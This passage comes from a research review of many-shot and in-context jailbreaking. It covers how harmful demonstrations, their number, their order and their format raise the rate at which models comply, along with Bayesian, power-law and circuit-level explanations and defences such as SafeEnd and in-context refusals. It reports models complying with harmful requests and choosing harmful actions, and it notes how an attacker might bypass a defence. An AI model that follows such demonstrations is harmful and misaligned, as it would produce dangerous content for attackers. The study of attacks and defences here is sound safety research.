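Gemini was the most susceptible model in the study. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers to 10.9% of the questions after financial demonstrations and to none after documents. Kimi K2.5 did so for 6.2% after demonstrations of false beliefs and 1.6% after financial ones. Liu and colleagues found no misaligned answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5 in either version.

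The last result comes from a quick screen with 32 answers per condition, so even if none of them is bad, the true rate could still be about 9%, which is not far below Grok's. Older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap either, even with up to 128 examples. Most of these models refused or became incoherent.

### Mixing harmful and benign demonstrations

Dai and Patel asked whether a model that sees an assistant comply with harmful requests in its prompt learns to comply in general or with harmful requests in particular. They combined these harmful demonstrations with benign ones, in which the assistant helpfully answers an ordinary request. Let $N_h$ and $N_b$ be the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and $P$ the probability that the model complies with a new harmful request. They compared three hypotheses.

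| Hypothesis | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | $P = f(N_b + N_h)$ | Any example of compliance has the same effect |
| Harmful count | $P = f(N_h)$ | Benign examples make no difference |
| Joint count | $P = f(N_b, N_h)$ | Benign examples matter, but not in the same way as harmful ones |

Under the joint-count hypothesis, benign examples could raise compliance (amplification) or lower it (dilution).

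The test used 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each request ran twice, with different randomly chosen demonstrations, on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, and a classifier labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal.

Dai and Patel first held the total number of examples fixed, at values from 4 to 128, and varied the harmful share. For Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance depended on that share at every total, which rules out the total-count hypothesis. For GPT-OSS, compliance hardly changed. The differences were statistically significant at four of the six totals, but at none when the benign examples were rewritten versions of the harmful requests, such as one asking how to build a PC. The paper rejects the hypothesis for all four models, but the evidence for GPT-OSS is thin.

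On the other three models, the rewrites did not have the same effect as the harmful requests, even though the two were similar in wording and length. Benign requests that only sounded dangerous did not have that effect either. These models were responding to what the assistant had agreed to do rather than to the style of the request.

To separate the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of benign ones, and fitted a logistic regression:

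$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of compliance. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is standard, adding $N_b$ benign examples multiplies the odds by

$$e^{\beta_2 \log(N_b+1)} = (N_b + 1)^{\beta_2}$$

For Gemma, $\beta_2$ is −0.201, so adding 31 benign examples multiplies the odds of compliance by $32^{-0.201} \approx 0.50$. A compliance rate of 60% without them would fall to about 43%.

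| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Effect of 31 benign examples on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

Gemma and Llama show dilution. OLMo's coefficient is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect, although an earlier training checkpoint of the same model showed amplification. Dai and Patel also report slight amplification for GPT-OSS, with a p-value of 0.011. This p-value is weak evidence because the regression treats about 42,000 replies as independent when they all come from the same 1,404 requests. Even if the estimate is correct, the effect would raise a compliance rate of 10% by only about one percentage point.

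The benign examples diluted the effect of the harmful ones even though they came first. The harmful examples were always next to the real request, so the dilution did not come from pushing them further away. The longer prompt also did not make these two models more compliant. By contrast, *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported that length mattered more than harmfulness for a group of models that included Llama 3.1, but its prompts also contained an explicit instruction.

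### Order and format

Dai and Patel also varied the order of 32 harmful and 32 benign examples. Compliance was highest when the harmful examples came last, immediately before the real request, lower when the two kinds were alternated or shuffled, and lowest when the harmful ones came at the beginning or in the middle. The gap between the highest and lowest compliance was 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS was again unaffected.

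The position of the harmful examples mattered most when there were few of them. With 16 harmful examples and 48 benign ones, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful examples came last. In every other arrangement it complied with 22% to 32%, compared with 22.4% when it saw no examples. With 48 harmful examples and 16 benign ones, alternating the two kinds produced slightly more compliance than putting the harmful ones last (72.5% against 68.3%), presumably because some harmful examples were still near the end. Placing corrupted examples late had no such consistent effect in the earlier experiments on film-review labels, so this pattern may be specific to compliance.

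A model can also copy the format of harmful demonstrations while still refusing the request. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either a neutral "Answer:" or a cheerful offer to help. Llama copied "Answer:" in 86.9% of its refusals and the cheerful offer in 51.5%. Gemma almost never copied the opening when it refused. It used the cheerful offer in 52.1% of the replies in which it complied and in 0.1% of its refusals.

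Llama provides the clearest evidence that imitating the examples' neutral opening is separate from imitating their compliance. When 16 of the 64 examples showed harmful compliance and the other 48 were benign, Llama copied the opening as readily as ever, but the benign examples brought its compliance 10.5 points below its level with no examples.

The cheerful opening also affected compliance differently across models, raising the rate by 9 to 16 points for Llama and OLMo and lowering it by 19 to 23 points for Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may make Gemma more cautious or disrupt how it normally writes when it complies.

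All of these are compliance rates, which count every reply that isn't a refusal, including useless ones. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used 330 replies in which GPT-4o mini had not refused a harmful request, and human annotators labelled only 73 of them (22%) as successful attacks. That share comes from a different model under different attacks, so it can't be used to convert the compliance rates here into rates of harmful answers. But it does show why Gemma's 51.1% is an upper limit on its rate of harmful answers and not an estimate of it. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, unless the mix of examples also changes how useful the non-refusals are.

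### Effects with and without an instruction

Both studies contain evidence that demonstrations can change behaviour without any explicit instruction to follow them. Dai and Patel placed their examples in earlier turns and then asked the harmful question. With 64 examples, Gemma's compliance rose by 34 to 42 points, depending on the share of examples that were harmful. The gap Liu and colleagues found between demonstrations and documents also appeared without a request to imitate.

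The studies together suggest that behaviour changes when the prompt shows an assistant doing something harmful just before the model's own reply, though only in susceptible models. They agree that exposure to harmful text does not explain the change, since the same advice had almost no effect when presented as a document. The format of the examples does not explain it either, since question-and-answer pairs had no effect under other labels and benign compliance did not substitute for harmful compliance. The studies measured different outcomes, with one finding bad answers to ordinary questions and the other finding non-refusal of harmful requests.

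The rest of the evidence from Liu and colleagues is harder to interpret because the four-way comparison of harmful and safe excerpts, the effects of message roles and the retrieval results all depend on an explicit request to continue. They show when a model will obey that request, but they cannot separate imitation from obedience. For example, Grok's resistance to tool messages might mean that it does not imitate tools, or only that it declines an instruction to do so.

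An instruction can also make models follow harmful examples that they would otherwise ignore. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 scenarios, each with a history of three harmful actions and a choice between two safe and two harmful next steps. Under a neutral system message, GPT-5.5 never chose a harmful step. When the system message also told it to act consistently with the history, it chose a harmful step in 96% of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 0% to 91%.

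The instruction's effect depended on the past actions shown with it. When all three were safe, no model chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time. GPT-5.5's rate was at most 3% when one of the three actions was harmful and reached 76% when two were. Rodríguez Salgado wrote the scenarios and harm ratings alone, and switched off the models' reasoning where possible, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. An attacker would also need to control the system message, or find an application whose own instructions ask for consistency.

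GPT-5.5 is one of the models for which Liu and colleagues found no gap, so a model without a gap is not necessarily immune. GPT-OSS-20B, which both 2026 studies included, may not be immune either. Dai and Patel found it almost unaffected by up to 128 demonstrations. But when Liu and colleagues asked it to continue harmful financial advice, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the prompt presented the advice neutrally.

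## Explanations of the effect and the defences drawn from them

The experiments on mixtures and framing identify prompts that change a model's behaviour, but they do not explain how a handful of examples can outweigh safety training. Some researchers treat each demonstration as evidence about what kind of assistant is answering. Others compare reading demonstrations to a short round of training, or search the network for the components that copy from the prompt. More than one of these accounts could be right, because they describe the same process at different levels. Some have also led to defences, whose results provide another test of the accounts.

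### Demonstrations as evidence

Wei, Wang and colleagues (October 2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, give a simple version of the evidence account. They treat a language model as a mixture of two distributions over text:

$$\mathbb{P} = \lambda\,\mathbb{P}_H + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{P}_S$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_H$ produces harmful answers, $\mathbb{P}_S$ produces safe ones, and $\lambda$ is the weight of $\mathbb{P}_H$. Safety training makes $\lambda$ small, but Wei and colleagues argue that $\lambda$ never reaches zero because the training text contains toxic material.

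They make three assumptions about the two distributions:

- Both assign the same probability to any request, so only the answers reveal which distribution produced a conversation.
- Each distribution answers a request in the same way whatever came before it.
- A typical harmful answer to a harmful request is more than $e^{\Delta}$ times as probable under $\mathbb{P}_H$ as under $\mathbb{P}_S$, and the reverse holds for a typical safe answer.

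Under these assumptions a harmful compliance demonstration teaches the model nothing new. It only raises the odds that the harmful distribution is the one in use. After $k$ such demonstrations $(q_i, a_i)$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\text{weight of } \mathbb{P}_H}{\text{weight of } \mathbb{P}_S} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\mathbb{P}_H(a_i \mid q_i)}{\mathbb{P}_S(a_i \mid q_i)} \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,e^{k\Delta}$$

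Wei and colleagues rate the harmfulness of an answer from 0 to 1 and ask how many demonstrations bring the model's expected harmfulness within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful distribution's. They show that the remaining gap is at most $(2/\lambda)e^{-k\Delta}$, so it is enough that

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If $\lambda = 0.0001$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 2$, the bound is $(0.69 + 9.21 + 2.30)/2 \approx 6.1$, so seven demonstrations are enough. Because $\lambda$ appears inside a logarithm, reducing it a hundredfold, to 0.000001, raises the requirement only to nine. If the model is right, lowering the initial probability of harmful behaviour does little to protect against a long prompt.

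The change is also abrupt. If each demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly $e^2$, or about 7.4, the weight of the harmful distribution grows as follows.

| Harmful demonstrations | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of $\mathbb{P}_H$ | 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 23% | 69% | 94% | 99% |

A tester who stopped at two demonstrations would see almost nothing wrong.

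The theorem has a counterpart for demonstrations of refusal, with $\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}$ in place of $\ln\frac{1}{\lambda}$. For the same values it gives $(0.69 + 0.0001 + 2.30)/2 \approx 1.5$, so two refusals are enough to keep the model close to the safe distribution. Wei and colleagues link this smaller number to their finding that one or two refusals help as a defence.

However, the second bound applies to a prompt that contains refusals and no harmful demonstrations. In that situation, the model in the example would need no refusals, because its expected harmfulness is already within 0.0001 of the safe distribution's. The bound gives a figure of two only because the inequality is loose. After seven harmful demonstrations, it would take four refusals to bring the weight of the harmful distribution back below 10%, if every example changed the odds by a factor of exactly $e^2$ in one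 direction or the other.

### The in-context attack and defence

Wei and colleagues tested the idea with an in-context attack, which places demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests before a new harmful request. They took the requests from AdvBench, a set of about 500. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on chat models from 2023. A dash means they reported no result for that number of demonstrations, usually because the prompt would not fit in the context window.

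| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Qwen-7B | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 12 | 43 | 1 |
| 10 | 87 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| 15 | 89 | – | 55 | 79 |
| 20 | – | – | – | 81 |

GPT-4's jump from 1% to 46% between five and ten demonstrations looks like the abrupt change that the theory predicts. Vicuna's results fit the theory less well. Its first demonstration multiplied the odds of success by about 8.6, while the next four multiplied them by about 1.7 each. A constant $\Delta$ would give the same factor every time. Averaging over requests could explain some of this flattening, since a model may be close to answering some requests and far from answering others.

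In the in-context defence, the developer reverses the examples by beginning each conversation with one or two harmful requests that the assistant refuses. Wei and colleagues first tried it against attacks that do not use demonstrations, including one that attaches an optimized string of characters to the request. When the attacker had prepared the string on other models, two refusals cut its success rate from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2, but only from 35% to 21% on Qwen. When the attacker optimized the string against the target model with the defence in place, the average over the three models fell from 65% to 40%. Ordinary performance barely changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, Vicuna went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4 from 8.89 to 9.24.

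The more relevant test for adversarial demonstrations tried the defence against the in-context attack. The developer's refusals came first in Vicuna's prompt, followed by the attacker's examples. These were the success rates, in per cent.

| Refusals at the start | 1 harmful demonstration | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 45 | 87 |
| 1 | 2 | 38 | 59 |
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 56 |

Adding refusals makes the attack less likely to succeed, but the attacker can outnumber them with harmful demonstrations. The figures are also a test of the two-distribution model, under which a refusal should divide the odds of success by the same factor however many harmful demonstrations accompany it. The first refusal divided the odds by about 4.3, 1.3 and 4.7 in the three columns. Rounding makes the 4.3 unreliable, but it can't explain the difference between 1.3 and 4.7.

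### Where the two-distribution model fails

Dai and Patel found in 2026 that the order of the demonstrations and the inclusion of benign examples both matter on some models. Under the odds formula, order should make no difference, because the formula multiplies one factor per demonstration. Benign examples should make no difference either, provided that both distributions answer harmless questions alike.

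The explanation is easier to repair for benign examples than for the order of examples. A polite answer to a harmless question may be slightly more typical of a safe assistant. If so, benign examples would be weak evidence of safety and would weaken the effect of the harmful ones. Accounting for order requires a larger change, such as giving later examples more weight or dropping the assumption that each distribution does not depend on the context.

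The model also has only one harmful distribution, so evidence of misconduct on one subject should raise the risk on every other subject. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), using requests about deception. Demonstrations about discrimination alone had no success, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception. A model with several harmful distributions could explain both results, because narrow examples would be evidence for one kind of misconduct, while varied examples would be evidence for an assistant that complies with anything.

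### The many-shot power law

Anil and colleagues measured how many-shot jailbreaking strengthens as demonstrations are added. The attack uses dozens or hundreds of demonstrations of harmful compliance, and it became practical in 2023 as models began to accept much longer prompts. On several kinds of task, it failed on Claude 2.0 with five demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. In a test of malign personality traits, about 128 demonstrations were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

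To detect changes before any attack succeeds, Anil and colleagues measured the probability of a particular harmful answer. They used its negative log-likelihood, which is 0 for a certain answer and rises as the answer becomes less probable. After $n$ demonstrations, the average followed

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning, and $K$ sets a lower limit, however many demonstrations are given. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot.

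With $K = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, going from 1 to 32 demonstrations multiplies the negative log-likelihood by $32^{-0.2} = 0.5$. Halving it again takes another 32-fold increase, to 1,024 demonstrations. The probability changes much faster. If the negative log-likelihood of a typical answer is 8 with one demonstration, its probability is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. With 32 demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood is 4 and the probability is about 1.8%. With 1,024, the negative log-likelihood is 2 and the probability is about 14%. The curve can therefore reveal an attack before it shows up in sampled answers. These probabilities are not attack success rates, however, because the curve tracks particular answers and a model may give a different harmful one.

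Ackerman and Panickssery reproduced the law on Llama 3.1 8B in 2025. Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks such as TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, which supports the view that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. Changing the format of the dialogue, for example by swapping the user and assistant tags, shifted the curve's starting level but had little effect on its slope. Training can change the starting level and, in some experiments, the slope.

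A power law describes the data but doesn't explain it, and the simple two-distribution model predicts a different shape. In the example with $\lambda = 0.0001$, the negative logarithm of the harmful distribution's weight falls by about 2 with each demonstration, from 9.2 to 7.2 to 5.2, and is close to zero by the sixth. A power law falls fastest at the beginning and then slows down. Averaging over many requests with different values of $\lambda$ and $\Delta$ might still produce a curve that resembles a power law.

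Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a more flexible version of the evidence account that can be fitted to such curves. The model holds prior beliefs about several possible tasks and updates them as it reads. For two tasks, the expected probability of the next example is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,sn+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,sn+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,sn} + \rho_- P_-^{\,sn}}$$

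where $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ are the prior probabilities of the right and wrong task, and $P_+$ and $P_-$ the probabilities that each gives to an example of the right one. The coefficient $s$ sets how much evidence one example carries. In many-shot jailbreaking, the "right" task is the one that the attacker demonstrates.

Arora and colleagues compared this Bayesian formula with the power law, a bounded power law and a logistic curve. They used small models trained on artificial data, where the true prior was known. All four formulas fitted complete curves about equally well, with typical errors just under 3% of the average value. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve, the Bayesian one predicted the rest most accurately, with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the power law, 8.1% for the logistic curve and 11.4% for the bounded power law.

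This supports using the formula, but it is weaker evidence that language models reason like Bayesians, because curves with no Bayesian interpretation fit the same data equally well. The formula also treats all examples as identical, so it can't explain the effects of their order. Its main advantage is that its parameters can be interpreted. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, they concluded that training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making that behaviour harder to learn from context.

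### Demonstrations as temporary training

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that harmful demonstrations act like harmful fine-tuning that lasts only as long as the prompt. Its evidence starts with the model's activations, the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer.

In one experiment, researchers took harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations and found the two directions along which the activations varied most, which roughly separate the two kinds of prompt. They then placed between 1 and 16 demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at its last token. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this activation lay in the harmful region after one demonstration. It moved steadily towards the benign region as the number rose to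 2, 4 and 8, and at 16 it was on the benign side.

The drift plausibly means that the model no longer classifies the request as one to refuse. However, Chen and colleagues report no matching run with harmless demonstrations, so some of the drift could come from the length or format of the prompt. Crossing the boundary also cannot be enough to make the model comply, because all the Qwen activations were on the benign side at 16 demonstrations, yet the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the benchmark requests even with 32 or more.

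#### The first-order argument

To explain the drift, Chen and colleagues consider what a small amount of real fine-tuning would do. Let $Z(x)$ be the activation for a request $x$, $J(x)$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and $g_i$ the gradient of the training loss on the $i$th harmful example. One training step on $N$ examples moves the weights against the average gradient $\bar{g}$. If the step size $\eta$ is small, the activation changes by approximately

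$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\eta\,J(x)\,\bar{g}, \qquad \bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

This is a first-order approximation, since it ignores terms in $\eta^2$ and above. Chen and colleagues combine it with earlier theoretical work showing that the effect of context on a transformer layer can be rewritten as a small change to that layer's weights. They conclude that processing the demonstrations is functionally equivalent to fine-tuning on them.

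The conclusion is too strong. The equation describes the effect of a training step, and its derivation starts by defining the new activation as the result of one. It does not show that reading the examples produces the same change. The earlier result does not show this either, because even if context acts like some change in the weights, that change need not follow the gradient of the loss on harmful answers.

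The approximation also works best for small changes, but the drift it has to explain is large enough to move a request across the boundary between harmful and benign. Because the formula averages over the $N$ examples, sixteen examples with similar gradients produce about the same shift as one, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. As written, the formula does not explain why more demonstrations make the attack stronger, which was the question Chen and colleagues set out to answer.

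At most, the argument supports an analogy: demonstrations push activations in a direction similar to the one fine-tuning would. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same examples and comparing the two shifts in activations. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test, although they acknowledge that the approximation omits details of the architecture and of text generation.

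#### SafeEnd

If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training, a safe demonstration might act like a corrective step. Chen and colleagues base a defence on this idea, SafeEnd, which adds one fixed example after the user's request and before the model answers. The example is a question about getting around security checks, followed by a short refusal. SafeEnd needs no access to the weights, and an application can add the example to every prompt.

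The table shows the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking, in per cent, on two sets of harmful requests. A safety classifier judged the answers.

| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

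The number of demonstrations used for the HarmBench figures is uncertain. Chen and colleagues label the results as using 32, but their separate test of longer prompts gives the same 63.5% for Llama at 64 demonstrations and the same 39.5% for Qwen at 256. In that test, Qwen's rate at 32 was 22.0%. With the defence, rates stayed at or below about 4% from 32 to 256 demonstrations, so the discrepancy affects the size of the improvement more than the finding that the defence lowers the rates.

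SafeEnd did better than defences that required training. The stronger of two such methods left an attack success rate of 25.0% for Llama on HarmBench, while the in-context defence of Wei and colleagues left 55.0%. SafeEnd also reduced the success rate of two multi-turn attacks, one of which had succeeded every time on GPT-4o, to 0.0% on every model.

The defence had only small side effects. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. Llama's average over seven tests of general ability and long-text comprehension fell from 33.9 to 33.6. These results show that the refusal does not make a model refuse everything that comes before it.

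#### A demonstration placed after the request

SafeEnd seems to work, but probably not for the reason given. Chen and colleagues write the total shift at the request $x$ as the sum of a harmful part from the attacker's context and a safe part from the added example:

$$\Delta Z(x) \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}}(x) + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$$

In the tested models, each token can draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. The safe example comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, and $\Delta Z_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is exactly zero there.

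The example can still affect the answer, because the answer's tokens come later and can draw on the harmful demonstrations, the request and the refusal. The defence must therefore change how the model responds to the request rather than how it first represents the request.

An experiment on placement supports this reading. Chen and colleagues put the same safe example at the start of the prompt, among the harmful demonstrations, or at the end. It can change the activations at the request only from the first two positions. On Llama, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with no defence, 58.0% with the safe example at the start, 42.5% with it among the demonstrations and 4.2% with it at the end. The safe example therefore worked best at the end, where it cannot make the proposed correction.

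Chen and colleagues also suggest that safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the activation space, which gives a single refusal an unusually strong effect and lets it outweigh many harmful examples. But a refusal that strong should also help at the start of the prompt. A simpler possibility is that the model imitates the most recent assistant reply, which fits Dai and Patel's experiments, where late examples had more influence. Wei and colleagues had already suggested placing refusals after an attacker's demonstrations.

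The defence also depends on the model heeding the example that the application adds after the request. An attacker who knows about this example could tell the model to disregard whatever follows the request. The reported attacks were not designed to defeat SafeEnd in this way, and Chen and colleagues list tests against more adaptive attackers as future work.

### Circuits that copy

A third line of research concerns which parts of a network carry information from the demonstrations to the answer. The main candidates are attention heads, components that let a token draw information from earlier tokens. Some, called induction heads, match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If a text contains "Anna Karenina" and "Anna" appears again, an induction head makes "Karenina" more likely.

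#### False demonstrations

In *Overthinking the Truth* (July 2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied how models imitate demonstrations with wrong labels. They used 14 classification tasks and swapped the labels consistently within each prompt. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. Confusion alone does not explain the drop, because on tasks with more than two labels, the model chose the particular wrong label implied by the demonstrations about twice as often as it did without them.

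Halawi and colleagues then checked what answer the model would have given partway through its computation. A transformer processes text in layers, and researchers can convert the activations after any layer directly into a prediction. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations, but it diverged at what the paper calls the critical layer. For GPT-J this happened between layers 13 and 14 on almost every task. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones.

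The model's intermediate answer was therefore often better than its final one. Switching off all layers after the 16th raised GPT-J's accuracy with false demonstrations from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct demonstrations only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Switching off just the attention heads in those late layers raised accuracy with false demonstrations almost as much (to 47.6%), while switching off the other main component, the feed-forward blocks, barely changed it (38.0%).

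To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues then looked for those that attended to the labels of earlier items from the same class when the model reached a new item. They called these false induction heads. Such a head matches items by meaning, unlike an ordinary induction head, so it connects a beet with the earlier tomato and garlic. They used a toy task about plants, sports and animals to choose the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads.

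Removing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average over the 14 real tasks, with little loss of accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely helped. This is stronger evidence than the activation drift, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause and saw the effect shrink.

This explanation is incomplete. More than 60% of the gap remained, perhaps because other heads also copy or because setting a head's output to zero disrupts the network in other ways. The benefit also differed between models. In GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, switching off the late heads lowered accuracy with false demonstrations from 45.2% to 44.4%. The experiments covered wrong labels, not harmful conduct, and most of the models had no safety training to overcome.

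#### From copying words to copying a rule

In many-shot jailbreaking, the model has to write a new answer to a new request, so a head that copies labels cannot by itself explain the attack. The model must take something more abstract from the examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, found a mechanism of this kind in a harmless task called off-by-one addition. The prompt shows sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asks for 3 + 3. A model that has picked up the pattern answers 7.

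All six models tested learned the task to some extent and improved with more examples. In this first test, the correct answer never appeared in the examples, so the models could not have copied it. The researchers then replaced selected activations in Gemma-2 9B with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums. If a replacement turned the answer from 7 back to 6, the replaced activations had helped to add the extra 1.

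Ye and colleagues found a chain of attention heads. At each false answer in the examples, one group of heads registers the difference between the expected sum and the number shown. At the final equals sign, a second group retrieves this difference and applies it to the new sum. The researchers call these function induction heads, because they carry over an operation where ordinary induction heads carry over a token. A last group appears to combine the results into an answer.

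Disabling six function induction heads reduced Gemma's accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%. The model went back to ordinary addition and got every sum right. Disabling six random heads had little effect. The same six heads also contributed to other tasks with an unexpected final step, such as shifting each multiple-choice answer to the next letter, though the model could sometimes do those tasks without them.

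A harmful demonstration might work through the same mechanism. The model might first prepare its ordinary reply, as it prepares the ordinary sum, and then apply a change inferred from the examples, such as agreeing where it would have objected. Ye and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have a similar structure, but they did not test this. They studied artificial tasks in which the change was a simple shift, and they do not claim that the same circuit handles every rule. Even in arithmetic, Gemma usually failed to apply the base-8 correction properly when only some sums needed it.

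Circuits also affect whether a defence can block adversarial demonstrations without harming useful in-context learning. Anil and colleagues showed that simplified models of induction heads can produce power laws like those of many-shot jailbreaking, and they warn that the attack may be hard to prevent if it shares circuits with ordinary learning from examples. The two ablation studies suggest different answers. Removing false induction heads reduced performance only slightly when the demonstrations were correct, but function induction heads also help with legitimate tasks, including simple ciphers. Removing either kind of head requires access to the model's weights.

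### Examples inside defensive prompts

Developers who cannot change a model's weights often rely on a system message that asks for safe behaviour, sometimes with a few examples. If the evidence account is right, examples of refusal should strengthen such a message. Wang, Yang and colleagues reported in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026) that the effect depends on how the message is worded.

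They compared a role prompt, which tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, with a task prompt, which tells it that its task is to give safe responses. They extended each prompt with either three ordinary questions and helpful answers or three harmful requests and refusals. They sent AdvBench requests disguised by six kinds of jailbreak, such as asking the model to play an amoral character. None of the six relied on harmful demonstrations, so the study shows how examples affect a defence in general. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

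| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + benign | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + benign | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
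| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts, by about 2 points on average, and weaken task prompts, by 6.6 points with benign examples and 8.7 with refusals. But these averages are not comparable, because the figures for task prompts include the reasoning model and those for role prompts leave it out. With all five models included, the average change for role prompts was +0.1 points with benign examples and −0.9 with refusals. Over all four of the study's datasets, the average change was negative for both kinds of prompt and both kinds of example, at −0.6 and −0.9 points for role prompts and −3.0 and −4.0 for task prompts. The results varied so much between models and datasets that even these averages do not reliably predict the effect in any one case.

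The harm to task prompts is the clearer finding. For Llama 2 and Qwen-7B, a task prompt with three benign examples was less safe than no defence. Wang and colleagues argue that the examples draw attention away from the instruction, and that longer examples should do more damage. Yet on both models the benign examples did more damage than the refusals, which they say were longer. The study used only one wording for each kind of prompt, so the difference between role and task prompts may also come from the wording.

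The evidence account has the most difficulty explaining the reasoning model's results. Three demonstrations of refusal lowered the model's rate of safe responses by 13.2 points under the role prompt and 15.9 under the task prompt, although refusals should be evidence for a safe assistant under either prompt.

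## Model size, instruction following and vulnerability

The same examples can make one model safer and another less safe, possibly because some models follow prompts more closely than others. In 2023, two groups of researchers suggested that following prompts closely makes a model easier to attack. If they are right, training that makes models more useful could also make adversarial demonstrations more dangerous.

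### The argument from obedience

Larger models follow patterns and instructions better than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models follow them better than base models. If an attack succeeds when the model follows a pattern in the prompt or an instruction that comes with it, larger and instruction-tuned models should be more vulnerable, unless something else about them offsets this.

That last condition often goes unstated. Ignoring bad answers that a model gives by accident, the attack success rate $A$ is a product of three probabilities:

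$$A = f \times (1-s) \times c$$

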